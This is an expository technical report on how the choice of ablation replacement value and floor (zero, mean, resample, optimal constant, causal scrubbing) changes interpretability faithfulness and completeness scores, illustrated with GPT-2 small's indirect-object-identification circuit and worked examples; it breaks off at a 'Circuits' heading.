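# How the choice of ablation baseline changes interpretability completeness scores

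## What an ablation score measures

Ablation is a way to test explanations of neural networks. A researcher replaces the activity of part of a network while it runs, so that the part no longer carries its usual information, and measures how the network's behaviour changes. If someone is right that a few parts perform a whole task, ablating everything else should leave performance roughly unchanged, and ablating those parts should make the network fail at the task. Papers usually report the result as a percentage.

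Ablation is a method used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a network does by its internal computations. A researcher can't just remove part of a running network, because later parts do arithmetic on its output, so the researcher must choose a number to replace that output. This choice can change the score a lot, sometimes reducing it to zero, even when the explanation, the network and the task stay the same.

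### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. An *activation* is the number, or list of numbers, that one part of the network computes for a given input. Activations change with every prompt, unlike the network's weights, which are fixed after training.

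At each token position the network keeps a running list of numbers, the *residual stream*. It starts out as a representation of the token itself. Each part of the network then reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after a given layer, some rescaling aside, as

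stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the starting representation and the outputs of all earlier parts of the network. In an ablation, the researcher replaces one term in this sum with another and lets the rest of the network compute as usual.

The two outputs in that sum come from attention heads and an MLP layer. An *attention head* picks out earlier tokens and writes information about them at the current position. An *MLP layer* (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately, passing the stream through many neurons and writing back the result. Much of the evidence on ablation comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers and 12 heads in each.

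A *circuit* is the set of model components, and the connections between them, that researchers claim produces a behaviour. Its *complement* is the rest of the model. Some researchers define circuits in terms of whole attention heads and MLP layers, while others use individual neurons or connections.

### The running example: indirect object identification

The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced this task as indirect object identification (IOI) and traced how GPT-2 small performs it. The circuit it describes has 26 attention heads, and a person can follow its steps. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others turn attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name.

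The usual measure of success is the *logit difference*, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues found that it averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such prompts. On a prompt with that difference, the model gives the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one. Even before any ablation, though, measures of how well the model does the task can disagree. The right name beat the wrong one in 99.3% of cases, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the same model's accuracy at only 79.7%, presumably because some third word often beats both names.

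Wang and colleagues built a second set of prompts, the "ABC" prompts, to remove the information about who is who while keeping the grammar. These use the same templates with three unrelated names. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives the example "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", which has no single right ending because no name repeats. Wang and colleagues used each head's average activation over ABC prompts as the replacement. An average over IOI prompts would still have contained the information that a name repeats, because every IOI prompt repeats one.

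An ablation score covers only the parts of the model that the researcher was prepared to ablate. In this experiment, Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left every MLP layer running. When they separately knocked out all the MLP layers after the first, the model could no longer do the task. Their circuit's score therefore measures how closely the model matches its full performance when it keeps 26 of its 144 heads and all of its MLP layers.

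### The score and its two free choices

In the notation of Miller and colleagues, slightly simplified, the ablated model is

F(x) = M(x | do(a = a')) for every activation a outside the circuit C

Here M is the intact model and x is the prompt. The "do" comes from the theory of causal inference: the experimenter sets the activation a to the value a' by force, whatever the network would have computed on its own. What comes out is a logit difference, an accuracy or a loss, and most papers then put it on a scale:

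score = (ablated − floor) / (intact − floor)

The *floor* is the performance that counts as 0%, and the intact model's performance counts as 100%.

The researcher chooses two values in the formula, the replacement value a' and the floor, and neither is a property of the circuit. Suppose the intact model has a logit difference of 4 and the circuit on its own reaches 3. The circuit scores 75% with a floor of 0, 67% with a floor of 1, and 80% with a floor of −1. If the floor stays at 0 but a different replacement value for the complement lowers the circuit's logit difference to 1, the score drops to 25%.

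Papers set the floor in different ways. Miller and colleagues follow Wang's group in dividing the ablated logit difference by the intact one, which implies a floor of zero, where the two names have equal logits. This score can fall outside the range from 0 to 100%. It is negative when the ablated model gives the wrong name a higher logit, and it exceeds 100% when the circuit alone favors the right name by a larger margin than the whole model does. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, set the floor by ablating every node in the graph. The replacement value then affects both the floor and the ablated run, so changing the ablation method changes two of the three numbers in the formula.

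The floor and the ablated run can involve replacing different parts of the model. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) sets its floor by replacing all attention heads and all MLP neurons with their averages. When it tests a circuit, however, it replaces only MLP neurons from layer 16 upwards and leaves the heads and the earlier layers intact. A circuit with no neurons could well score above zero, because it would still have those heads and layers.

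Much of the confusion in this literature comes from the word "baseline", which authors use for both choices. Here, "replacement value" means the value put into the network and "floor" means the bottom of the scale. Arora and colleagues use "baseline" for the model's performance with every node ablated, which is a floor. They also use "zero baseline" to mean the value zero as the reference point for measuring a neuron's activation. The survey by Barez and colleagues defines "baseline loss" as the loss after substituting zeros, averages or random noise.

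### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

*Faithfulness* is how closely the network behaves like the intact model when only the circuit is left working. Wang and colleagues measured it as |F(M) − F(C)|, where F(M) is the intact model's average logit difference and F(C) is the same average with everything outside the circuit C ablated. A smaller gap means a more faithful circuit. Most later papers use the ratio instead.

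A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. If a network has two copies of the same mechanism and either one is enough, a circuit with only one copy can be perfectly faithful. "Interpretability in the Wild" defines a *completeness test* that can detect the missing copy. The test removes a set K of the circuit's parts from both the circuit C and the full model M, then compares their task performance F. The gap |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every choice of K. In the example, if K is the copy in the circuit, removing it leaves the circuit with nothing, while the full model still has the other copy, so the gap is large.

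*Minimality* tests whether a circuit contains unnecessary parts. For each part v, there should be a set K of other circuit parts such that removing v after removing K clearly changes performance.

Other authors define "completeness" differently. In the survey by Barez and colleagues, it means how much of the behaviour the identified components account for. One of their measures for it is loss recovered, which is the general score above computed with losses, and this report uses *completeness score* in that sense. For Arora and colleagues, completeness is the score of the complement working alone, with the circuit ablated, so a perfect circuit gets 0. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses plain accuracy to measure much the same thing, which it calls "necessity (completeness)". Readers therefore need to check a paper's definition, because a completeness of 0.05 is poor if it means loss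 recovered but close to ideal under Arora and colleagues' definition. *Necessity* is the clearer word for what is measured by ablating the circuit itself.

### Which way damage pushes each test

A replacement value can hurt performance beyond the effect of removing information. Wang and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary value for the network, and later parts may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset. Removing that offset can lower performance even if the head carried no information about Mary or John. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the harm from a misleading replacement "spoofing". An ablation score combines both effects, and how spoofing changes the score depends on which parts the researcher ablated.

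| Test | What the researcher ablates | Result that favours the circuit | Effect of extra damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The complement | Performance close to the intact model's | The circuit looks worse |
| Necessity | The circuit | Performance close to the floor | The circuit looks better |
| Completeness test | The same circuit parts K, in the full model and in the circuit alone | The two runs agree | The circuit usually looks worse, because the run with the complement ablated takes most of the damage |
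| Minimality | One circuit part, after removing others | A clear change | The part tends to look more needed |

A poor replacement value thus makes a researcher too pessimistic about whether the circuit is enough and too confident that the model needs it.

The two errors probably differ in size, since a small circuit has a large complement. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit, counted at the token positions where they act, make up 1.1% of all pairs of head and position, and a faithfulness test replaces nearly everything else. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests all its circuits with activations from corrupted prompts, which are near copies of the originals altered so that the right answer changes. With average activations instead, two circuits for a task about Python documentation strings, one in Gemma-3-1B and one in Llama-3.2-3B, scored 0.00, while a circuit for the same task in Llama-3.2-1B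 still scored 0.92. The circuits whose scores changed little generally kept most of the network, which fits the idea that sensitivity to the choice of replacement grows with the number of connections ablated.

Necessity looks steadier. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablated circuits for six tasks in five models, first with zeros and then with averages. For circuits of whole heads and MLP blocks, under one of their two search methods, mean necessity came to 0.56 with zeros and 0.59 with averages. Part of this steadiness comes from how they calculate it. Removing any parts at all does some damage, so they also ablate a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks, and count only the difference:

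necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / intact accuracy

The subtraction removes harm that the replacement would do to any part of that kind and leaves harm specific to the circuit's own parts. With individual neurons as the parts, the two Llama models did show a gap under the other search method, with necessity at 0.48 and 0.49 for zeros but 0.39 and 0.36 for averages. Zeros, the harsher-looking replacement, made the circuit seem more necessary, as the table would suggest.

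Li and Subramani also give a reason to be cautious about necessity, however it is calculated. For the same whole-component circuits, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits did, so the parts were necessary for more or less every task.

The directions in the table are tendencies, because some parts of a model work against the right answer. The IOI circuit, for example, contains heads that push the model away from the correct name, and ablating one of them raises the logit difference. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar result on Llama-3B. With all other heads set to zero, one comparison set of heads preserved more of the model's accuracy on several languages than the proposed circuit did, yet removing that set did much less harm than removing the circuit. The paper concludes that a high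 faithfulness score under zero ablation can reflect redundancy or the removal of heads that were interfering.

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of replacement value partly defines the task. On their account, a researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever makes GPT-2 small produce a name at all should use zeros, because averages over ABC prompts preserve the information that a name comes next. If the researcher takes that as given and wants to know how the model picks Mary, the averages are the right choice. Percentages reported for "the IOI circuit" under these two methods therefore measure different things.

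The same ambiguity is a bigger problem when the network is an agent, a system that acts in an environment, and the claim is about its objective. An agent's objective is the outcome its internal computation steers towards, as distinct from its skills and its beliefs about the world. If an agent stops reaching the exit of a maze after an ablation, it may have lost its aim, its knowledge of where the exit is, or its ability to turn corners, and the score falls in each case. What does a researcher have to replace, and with what, before a percentage supports a claim about how a model works or what an agent is trying to achieve?

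## Zero, mean and resample ablation

Researchers usually fill the gap left by an ablated part in one of three ways. Write a(x) for the activation that the part would compute on a prompt x, and a' for the replacement value:

zero ablation: a' = 0

mean ablation: a' = [a(x₁) + a(x₂) + … + a(xₙ)] / n, where x₁ to xₙ come from D

resample ablation: a' = a(x'), where x' is another input drawn at random from D

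D is the *reference distribution*, the set of inputs that supplies the replacement. When the activation is a list of numbers, mean ablation averages each number separately, while resample ablation copies the whole list from a single input. Both methods are fully specified only once the researcher chooses D, whereas zero ablation doesn't use D and always inserts zeros.

### A worked example

Suppose a component outputs a = 5 + s, where s is +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half. Later layers subtract 5, so the model's answer is a − 5 = s. The correct answer is also s, so the intact model makes no mistakes. The table gives the squared error after each kind of ablation.

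| Replacement | Model's answer | Error when s = +1 | Error when s = −1 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero | −5 | 36 | 16 | 26 |
| Mean (a' = 5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Resample (a' = 4 or 6) | −1 or +1, at random | 0 or 4 | 0 or 4 | 2 |

Zero ablation gives an error of 26, of which only 1 comes from losing s. The other 25 comes from removing the constant 5. This constant carries no information about the input, but later layers still subtract it when the component is ablated. The ablated model does worse than a model that always outputs 0, which would have an error of 1.

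Mean ablation keeps the 5 but removes s. The remaining error of 1 is the variance of s, which measures how much the right answer varies around its average.

Resampling also keeps the 5, but it replaces s with the value from another input. Half the time the two values match, and half the time the answer is off by 2, which gives a squared error of 4. The mean squared error is therefore 2, twice the variance of s. Half of this error comes from losing the true signal and half from adding a false one.

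### What the reference distribution holds constant

Mean and resample ablation both preserved the 5 because every input in D produces it. Miller and colleagues state the general principle that these two methods delete information that varies across the reference distribution and preserve information that is constant.

The choice of D can therefore hide a component's effect. Suppose D contains only inputs with s = +1, and the researcher tests the model on the same inputs. The mean and every resampled value are then 6, so the error after either ablation is 0, and the component looks useless even though the model relies on it entirely. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their averages from ABC prompts, in which no name repeats.

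Miller and colleagues demonstrated the principle on a network whose algorithm they knew in advance. They used Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One such model outputs, at each position in a string, the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. The model uses the connection from the input to its one working attention head only to get each token's position. Positions are the same in every string, so resampling preserves this information and the connection seems unnecessary, whereas zero ablation removes the information and makes the connection seem essential.

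This had already led to a misleading result. Earlier researchers had defined the correct circuit as the connections needed under zero ablation, then graded three automatic circuit-finding methods that used resampling or approximated it. All three appeared to miss parts of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues graded them against the connections needed under resampling, all three found the circuit perfectly. They also modified two of the methods to work on connections instead of whole components, so the replacement value was not the only change. Still, resampling gives a method no basis for keeping the position connection.

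Trained models have no known correct circuit to grade against, and different ablation choices lead to different circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that varying the type of resampling, together with several other search settings, produced many different IOI circuits in GPT-2 small.

Ablating with a broader reference distribution removes more information, because less is constant across it. Miller and colleagues advise using zeros if the circuit should include whatever makes GPT-2 small produce a name at all. A reader of their post on the results objected that averages over ordinary web text should work equally well, since most web text doesn't call for a name next, and that "mean ablation" is underspecified without a dataset. Miller and colleagues agreed that their wording was imprecise.

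Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) used a broad average of this kind in *Circuit Breaking*. They tried to stop GPT-2 small from writing toxic text by cutting a few of its 11,611 internal connections. They defined the mean over the model's training data, using 10,000 samples of web text as a stand-in. One search found 12 connections to set to zero and another found 84 to replace with their means, with roughly similar effects on toxicity. Zeroing may have needed fewer cuts because it removes a connection's constant part as well as its varying part. But the two searches also weighted toxicity slightly differently, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole gap between 12 and 84.

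#### The size of the sample

A mean has to come from a finite number of inputs, and a small sample leaves some false signal in it. In the worked example, averaging over n inputs gives an expected error of

1 + 1/n

which is 2 for a single input, 1.14 for seven and 1.01 for a hundred. Resample ablation is, in this simple case, mean ablation with a sample of one.

The same thing seems to happen in real circuits. Wang and colleagues used around seven ABC prompts per sentence template in their reference set. Miller and colleagues recomputed the IOI circuit's score with reference sets of different sizes and found that faithfulness rose steadily as the set grew. They hypothesize that noisy averages over a few prompts push the model towards particular wrong answers, while averages over many prompts only remove information. They also suspect that the small sample was accidental. The public version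 of the IOI code divides the requested number of prompts among the templates, so a researcher who asks for 100 gets only a handful for each template.

#### Averaging per position or over all positions

In a transformer, a component produces an activation at every token position, so the researcher must also decide what to average over. Writing aₚ(x) for the activation at position p, the two options are:

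per position: a'ₚ = the average of aₚ(xᵢ) over the inputs xᵢ

over all positions: a' = the average of aₚ(xᵢ) over the inputs xᵢ and the positions p

Wang and colleagues averaged activations separately at each position. This makes sense for their prompts because sentences from one template line up word for word, so the tenth token plays the same grammatical role in each. The average preserves that role and removes the particular names. In ordinary web text, the tenth token could be anything, so a per-position average preserves little information beyond the position itself.

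Replacing a component's output with its average over all positions removes any difference between positions. Suppose the component in the worked example has its constant of 5 only at the last of ten tokens, where the model gives its answer, and outputs 1 at the other nine. The average over all positions is 1.4. With 1.4 inserted at the last token, the model answers −3.6 and the expected error is 13.96, about half the error under zero ablation. In the Tracr model, an average over all positions would erase the position information that a per-position average keeps.

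### Redwood Research's case for resampling

The strongest argument for resample ablation over zero and mean ablation comes from *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The argument starts from what researchers mean when they say that a component "doesn't matter". They usually mean that its output carries no information relevant to the task. They can't mean that the model never uses the output, because replacing it with enormous numbers would wreck almost any model. Even when the output carries no relevant information, the model may still need it to look normal.

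We can change the worked example so that later layers compute (a − 5)² instead of a − 5, and the right answer is 1 on every input. The component always outputs 4 or 6, and both values give 1, so the model is always correct. Resampling swaps one value for the other and leaves the answer at 1. Mean ablation inserts a 5, which the component never outputs, and changes the answer to 0. Zero ablation changes it to 25. Only resampling correctly shows that, in this example, the rest of the model doesn't need any information about the input from the component.

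Redwood Research lists three ways in which zero and mean ablation go wrong.

#### Off-distribution activations

A component may never output zero or its mean activation. For example, if its activations form a ring, their mean lies in the empty middle. The later layers were not trained on such values, so a change in performance may be weak evidence about how the model works in normal use.

In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) found such gaps when they plotted the activations of single attention neurons, the individual numbers inside attention heads. A minority of neurons had two separate peaks, neither at zero. Most were spread fairly evenly around zero, which makes zero and the mean nearly the same value and also the most common one. That weakens the argument as it applies to single neurons, but less so for whole components, because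 each number in a long list can often be near zero even if they are never all near zero at once.

Pochinkov and colleagues found that resampling usually did the most harm in their tests, whereas it should do the least if unusual activations were the main source of damage. They ablated randomly chosen attention neurons in four models. When they ablated half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, its next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 50% with means, 48% with zeros, and between 18% and 27% with resampled activations. A fourth method, which inserts each neuron's most common value, kept accuracy slightly higher, at 51%.

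This isn't quite a test of Redwood's proposal, because Pochinkov and colleagues took the resampled activations from random characters, random tokens and machine-generated text, none of which is the normal input to these models. The strangeness of the text probably doesn't explain all of the damage, though. Generated text, presumably the least strange of the three, did the most harm to Mistral's accuracy and the least to OPT 1.3B's. Much of the damage is what the worked example would predict from inserting false signals. An exception was RoBERTa with 90% of its neurons ablated, where activations from random tokens gave a lower loss than zeros or means did.

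#### Unpredictable effects on performance

Suppose a model estimates a quantity, and replacing the activation of a module that is irrelevant on the data in question with its mean happens to raise the estimate by 1. If the right answer is 10 and the model's original estimate is 11, mean ablation moves it to 12 and the module looks useful. If the original estimate is 9, mean ablation moves it to 10 and the module looks harmful. Both conclusions are wrong, because the change only reflects how the model happens to respond to a value the module never produces. Resample ablation avoids this problem by inserting only values the module does produce.

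But resampling can introduce its own bias. Miller and colleagues examined a circuit that the language model Pythia 2.8B uses to recall which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean ablation leaves the model with no information about the sport, so its accuracy is 33%, the same as guessing. Resample ablation lowers accuracy to 0% because the replacement activations come from an athlete in another sport and push the model towards that sport. The 0% therefore reflects information about the wrong athlete rather than a lack of information.

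The same issue came up when a reader of their post asked whether anyone would want mean ablation except as a cheap approximation to resampling. Miller and colleagues replied that the two cost the same, and that resampling biases the model towards one particular wrong output. The reader then explained that he or she had in mind a more expensive procedure, which runs the model with many different resampled values and averages the results. In symbols, if f(x, a') is the model's output on x with a' inserted, the two methods are different shortcuts to the same quantity:

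full average: the mean of f(x, a(x')) over all x' in D

mean ablation: f(x, the mean of a(x') over all x' in D)

resample ablation: f(x, a(x')) for one x'

Averaging over many draws answers part of the objection, because it removes the push towards any one wrong answer. But the score still depends on whether the researcher averages the answers or the errors. In the original worked example, the average answer over many resampled runs is 0, which gives an error of 1, the same as under mean ablation. If the researcher instead measures the error of each run and averages those errors, the result is still 2.

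The 0% in the sports test also seems to result more from the reference distribution than from resampling itself. If the replacement came from a random athlete and the three sports were equally common, it would indicate the right sport a third of the time, and a model that relied on it would score about 33%.

#### Lost variation

The third argument is that zero and mean ablation remove the variation in a module's output, and the model may depend on that variation. Redwood's example is a model trained with dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. The model has three modules, M1, M2 and M3, and normally computes its answer from M1 and M2. When dropout switches off M2, the model uses M3 instead and does almost as well.

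A researcher now wants to know whether M2 matters. If M2's average output is 0, zero and mean ablation are the same operation. Removing M2's output this way resembles dropout, so M3 takes over and performance barely changes. The researcher wrongly concludes that M2 was doing nothing. Resample ablation instead replaces M2's output with its output on another input. That output looks normal, so M3 stays idle, the model uses the wrong information, and performance clearly drops.

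Redwood concedes that the example is somewhat unrealistic, though later sections describe trained models with backup components that behave similarly. A defender of mean ablation could also say that the researcher has misread a correct result. Mean ablation correctly shows that the model can work without M2, and resampling correctly shows that it normally uses M2's output. Redwood's argument succeeds only because an explanation of how a model works is a claim about what the model normally uses.

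#### When zero is the right choice

The reader who questioned mean ablation also suggested that each clearly stated question has a correct kind of ablation, and that zero ablation is correct for "how do we reproduce this behavior from scratch". Miller and colleagues agreed. Rebuilding the first worked model from as few parts as possible would require the component that supplies the 5, and of the three methods, only zero ablation shows this.

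It is hard to define what counts as scratch, though, because a zero-ablation score depends partly on where a network stores its constants. If we rewrite that model so that the component outputs s and the later layers no longer subtract 5, it gives the same answer to every input by essentially the same computation, but the error after zero ablation falls from 26 to 1. Mean and resample ablation give errors of 1 and 2 in both versions. Replacing the component's output with its average over broad web text, as the same reader proposed, removes much of what is specific to a task without this dependence.

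### Causal scrubbing and conditional resampling

Plain resampling tests whether a component matters, but most explanations also include a claim about the component's function. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues note in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an early draft of the Redwood post, that ordinary ablations suit claims about which components are important but are much less suited to claims about the information each one processes. Their method, *causal scrubbing*, uses an explanation to determine which activations can be resampled. If a component only represents some feature of the input, its activation on any other input with the same feature should work just as well.

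This kind of replacement is *conditional resampling*. Where g(x) is the feature that the component supposedly represents,

a' = a(x'), with x' drawn from those inputs in D for which g(x') = g(x)

How strict the condition is depends on g. If g is the same for every input, the formula reduces to plain resampling, which tests the claim that the component doesn't matter at all. If g is different for every input, the only permitted replacement is the original activation, so the ablation tests nothing. For an agent in a maze, g might be the location of the exit, and the researcher would take the activation from a different maze with its exit in the same place.

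Redwood Research illustrates the full method with a model that receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D combines their results to check whether at least one of those two numbers is. The hypothesis also assumes that the third number doesn't matter, and neither does part C, which also feeds into D.

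1. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small diagram of features and matches each feature to a part of the model.
2. A program draws an original input, say (5, 6, 7), and keeps its correct label for scoring.
3. It starts at the output and works backwards. Part D should represent only "at least one number is greater than 3", which is true here, so the program draws another input for which it is also true, say (1, 9, 2).
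4. It moves to the parts that feed D, and now has to match the new input. For A it needs an input whose first number is not greater than 3, such as (2, 0, 5). For B it needs one whose second number is greater than 3, such as (6, 5, 1).
5. It feeds A the first number from A's input and fills A's other two numbers from an unrelated input. It treats B in the same way.
6. For C, it takes the activation on any input at all.
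7. It computes D from these activations, then the model's output, and measures the loss against the original label.
8. It repeats this many times and compares the average loss with the intact model's.

A ends up as "no", although the first number of the original input was 5. This is allowed because, under the hypothesis, only D's value affects the output, and D should still be true. If the loss rises, the model was using something that the hypothesis left out.

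When several unimportant parts feed the same component, the program takes all their activations from one random input. This matters because resampling the parts separately also destroys relations between them. For example, suppose two parts both output s and a later layer subtracts one from the other, so the result is always 0. The result stays 0 when both values are resampled from the same input, but it becomes 2 or −2 half the time when they are resampled from different inputs.

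Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses balances. One claim concerned which three heads pass important information to the output, and two more concerned how those heads compute it. Recovered performance was measured on a scale where the intact model's loss is 100% and the loss with shuffled labels is 0%. Testing the first claim with one of the other two recovered 88% or 84%, depending on which was added, and testing all three together recovered 72%. More specific claims allow more activations to be replaced, and the test of the final hypothesis combined activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run.

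Conversely, a hypothesis can score higher by permitting fewer swaps. Redwood also tested a simple account of induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated text by finding an earlier copy of the current token and predicting whatever followed it. The account recovered only 35% of performance in a two-layer model. Redwood then allowed information to flow along additional paths and let the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one, which raised the figure to 86%. Part of that rise presumably reflects a more accurate explanation, and part could come from forbidding more swaps. A hypothesis under which everything matters permits no swaps and scores 100%, so the percentage means little without knowing how much the hypothesis ruled out.

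One of the authors later conceded in a comment on the post that they had been wrong to think they understood such figures. They wrote that 95% would have suggested a basically correct explanation, but that lower figures could describe one that is mostly right or one too incomplete to be useful. In another comment, one of the authors still defends the metric as the most reasonable available, and suggests that few people adopted it partly because it makes their explanations look bad. The computation required is another obstacle, because the method follows every path from input to output separately. Miller and colleagues left such experiments out of their study because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

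Conditional resampling also needs other inputs that match exactly on g, and there may be none if the feature varies continuously, as a distance does. Very specific features have the same problem. Redwood Research gives the example of a text with a particular first name at three given positions and a particular surname at three others. There is probably only one such text on the web, so it can only be swapped with itself.

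The method also cannot separate two features that always occur together in the reference distribution D, because they permit exactly the same swaps. If every maze in D has its exit in the top right corner, an activation that represents the exit and one that represents the corner will get the same score.

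## Optimal ablation and the two ways a replacement does damage

Zero, mean and resample ablation each set the replacement value by a rule, regardless of how much damage it does. Li and Janson's *optimal ablation* instead replaces an activation with the constant that minimizes the ablated model's loss.

### The argument for a fitted constant

Li and Janson begin by asking how well the model could have performed on a task, at best, without a given component. They derive four requirements from this question.

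1. "Performance" means how closely the ablated model's predictions match the intact model's. Li and Janson measure the mismatch as KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical.
2. "The model could have achieved" means that the researcher changes only the component's value and leaves the rest of the network alone.
3. "Without this component" means that the replacement carries no information about the current input.
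4. "Best" means that the researcher uses whichever permitted replacement gives the lowest loss.

An ablation can improve a model's score against correct answers, as happens when the ablated IOI heads are ones that make the right name less likely. This can't happen when the ablated model is compared with the intact model's predictions, because a perfect match scores zero and no ablation can do better.

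A *total ablation* satisfies the requirement about information because the replacement a' is statistically independent of the input x. Zeros, the mean and a randomly resampled activation all qualify. In a *partial ablation*, a' can depend on x. Adding random noise to an activation is partial because some of the original value remains. Taking the activation from a near copy of the prompt is partial because the copy shares most of the prompt's words. Conditional resampling, which picks an input that matches x on some feature, is also partial.

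The requirement to use the lowest loss is the most disputable. The argument for it is that every total ablation of a component removes all of its information, so if one raises the loss by 1 and another raises it by 3, lost information can explain at most 1. The other 2 must come from something the second replacement added.

Li and Janson call this added harm *spoofing*, as opposed to the *deletion* of information, and it can happen in two ways. A replacement can make later layers process x as if it were a different input. It can also contradict what the rest of the network still represents about x, giving later layers a combination that never occurred in training.

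Li and Janson imagine a classifier that relies on one component to tell its two possible inputs apart, to show how deleting information differs from mistaking one input for another. If the component's information is deleted, the classifier should give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. If the researcher instead inserts the activation from the other input, the classifier puts all its probability on the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

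Resampling did much more harm on IOI than on Greater-Than, a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. On IOI, the best small circuit under resampling had a loss of 1.779, compared with 0.176 for the best under optimal ablation. On Greater-Than, the losses were 0.056 and 0.029. Contradictory information probably explains why resampling did more harm on IOI. The Greater-Than prompts share one template, so a resampled activation comes from the same position in the same template, whereas the IOI prompts have several templates and a resampled activation may come from a different part of a different sentence.

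### Proof that the optimal constant does the least damage

Let f(x) be the intact model's output, f(x, c) its output with the constant c inserted, and L the mismatch between the two. The loss gap for c is

g(c) = the average of L(f(x, c), f(x)) over all x in D

and the optimal constant a\* is the c with the smallest g(c). A total ablation draws its replacement A without regard to x, so its gap is the average of g(A) over the values A can take. Each of those is at least g(a\*), so their average is too. No total ablation can therefore show a smaller gap than the optimal constant.

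The proof doesn't cover partial ablations, whose replacements can vary with x. In the extreme case, the replacement is the original activation and the gap is zero.

If the score uses this loss, optimal ablation is therefore the most lenient total ablation for a faithfulness test and the strictest for a necessity test. A circuit that fails the faithfulness test even with optimal constants has a real gap, but passing is weaker evidence.

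Li and Janson found no general formula for a\*, so researchers have to search for it. They start from the mean and use stochastic gradient descent. They run a batch of prompts with the current constant inserted, work out which small change to the constant would lower the loss, make that change and repeat.

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), a paper on pruning networks, does give a formula that uses the slope and curvature of the loss around each original activation:

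c = average activation weighted by curvature − (average slope / average curvature)

The formula gives more weight to inputs where the loss has higher curvature, and a nonzero average slope moves the constant further from the mean. When the curvature is the same for every input and the average slope is zero, the formula gives the ordinary mean.

### When the mean makes a component look important

Suppose a component outputs a = +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, and later layers compute a². This is a simpler version of the earlier (a − 5)² model. The model always gives the correct answer, 1, and doesn't use the difference between +1 and −1. Replacing a with a constant c gives a squared error of (c² − 1)². The table compares this model with the first worked example, where a = 5 + s and the answer is a − 5.

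| Replacement | Average error, answer a² | Average error, answer a − 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 26 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Resample | 0 | 2 |
| Optimal constant | 0 | 1 |

As in the earlier version, inserting the mean changes the first model's answer from 1 to 0, so mean ablation makes an uninformative component look important. Resampling gives the right result in the first model but doubles the error in the second. The optimal constant, which is +1 or −1 in the first model and 5 in the second, has the lowest error in both.

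Li and Janson show that the mean is the optimal constant when the loss is squared error and later layers respond linearly to the component, as in the a − 5 model. They argue that most models are far from linear, so the mean can be an arbitrarily bad choice.

The a² model also shows how a search for the constant can fail. The error is lowest at c = 1 and c = −1 and peaks between them at c = 0, which is the mean. The slope at the peak is zero, so gradient descent started exactly there would never move. A mean computed from a finite sample will usually be slightly off 0, which is enough for the search to reach 1 or −1. The curvature formula, however, returns 0, the worst constant between the component's two actual outputs, because the slope is 0 and the curvature is 8 at both outputs.

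### Measurements on GPT-2 small

Li and Janson compared six kinds of ablation on the IOI task by ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks in turn. In *counterfactual ablation*, the replacement comes from a near copy of the prompt with different names. *Counterfactual mean ablation* averages over such copies. The last column of the table shows the gap under optimal ablation as a share of the gap under each method, for the median component.

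| Ablation | Average loss gap | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 1 | 88.9% |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 0.907 | 100% |

If the argument for using the lowest loss is right, spoofing accounts for about two thirds of the damage from mean-ablating the median component and nearly nine tenths of the damage from zero-ablating it.

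Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation as the reference because they consider it the best earlier estimate of deletion. Optimal ablation ranks components in much the same order of importance (rank correlation 0.907) and doesn't require anyone to write matching prompts. The sizes of the gaps agree less well. For the median component, the optimal gap is 88.9% of the counterfactual gap, but the average optimal gap is only about 12% of the average counterfactual gap. A few components must account for most of this difference, and the averages alone don't show whether counterfactual ablation overstates their importance or optimal ablation, by fitting its constants, understates it.

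#### Circuits

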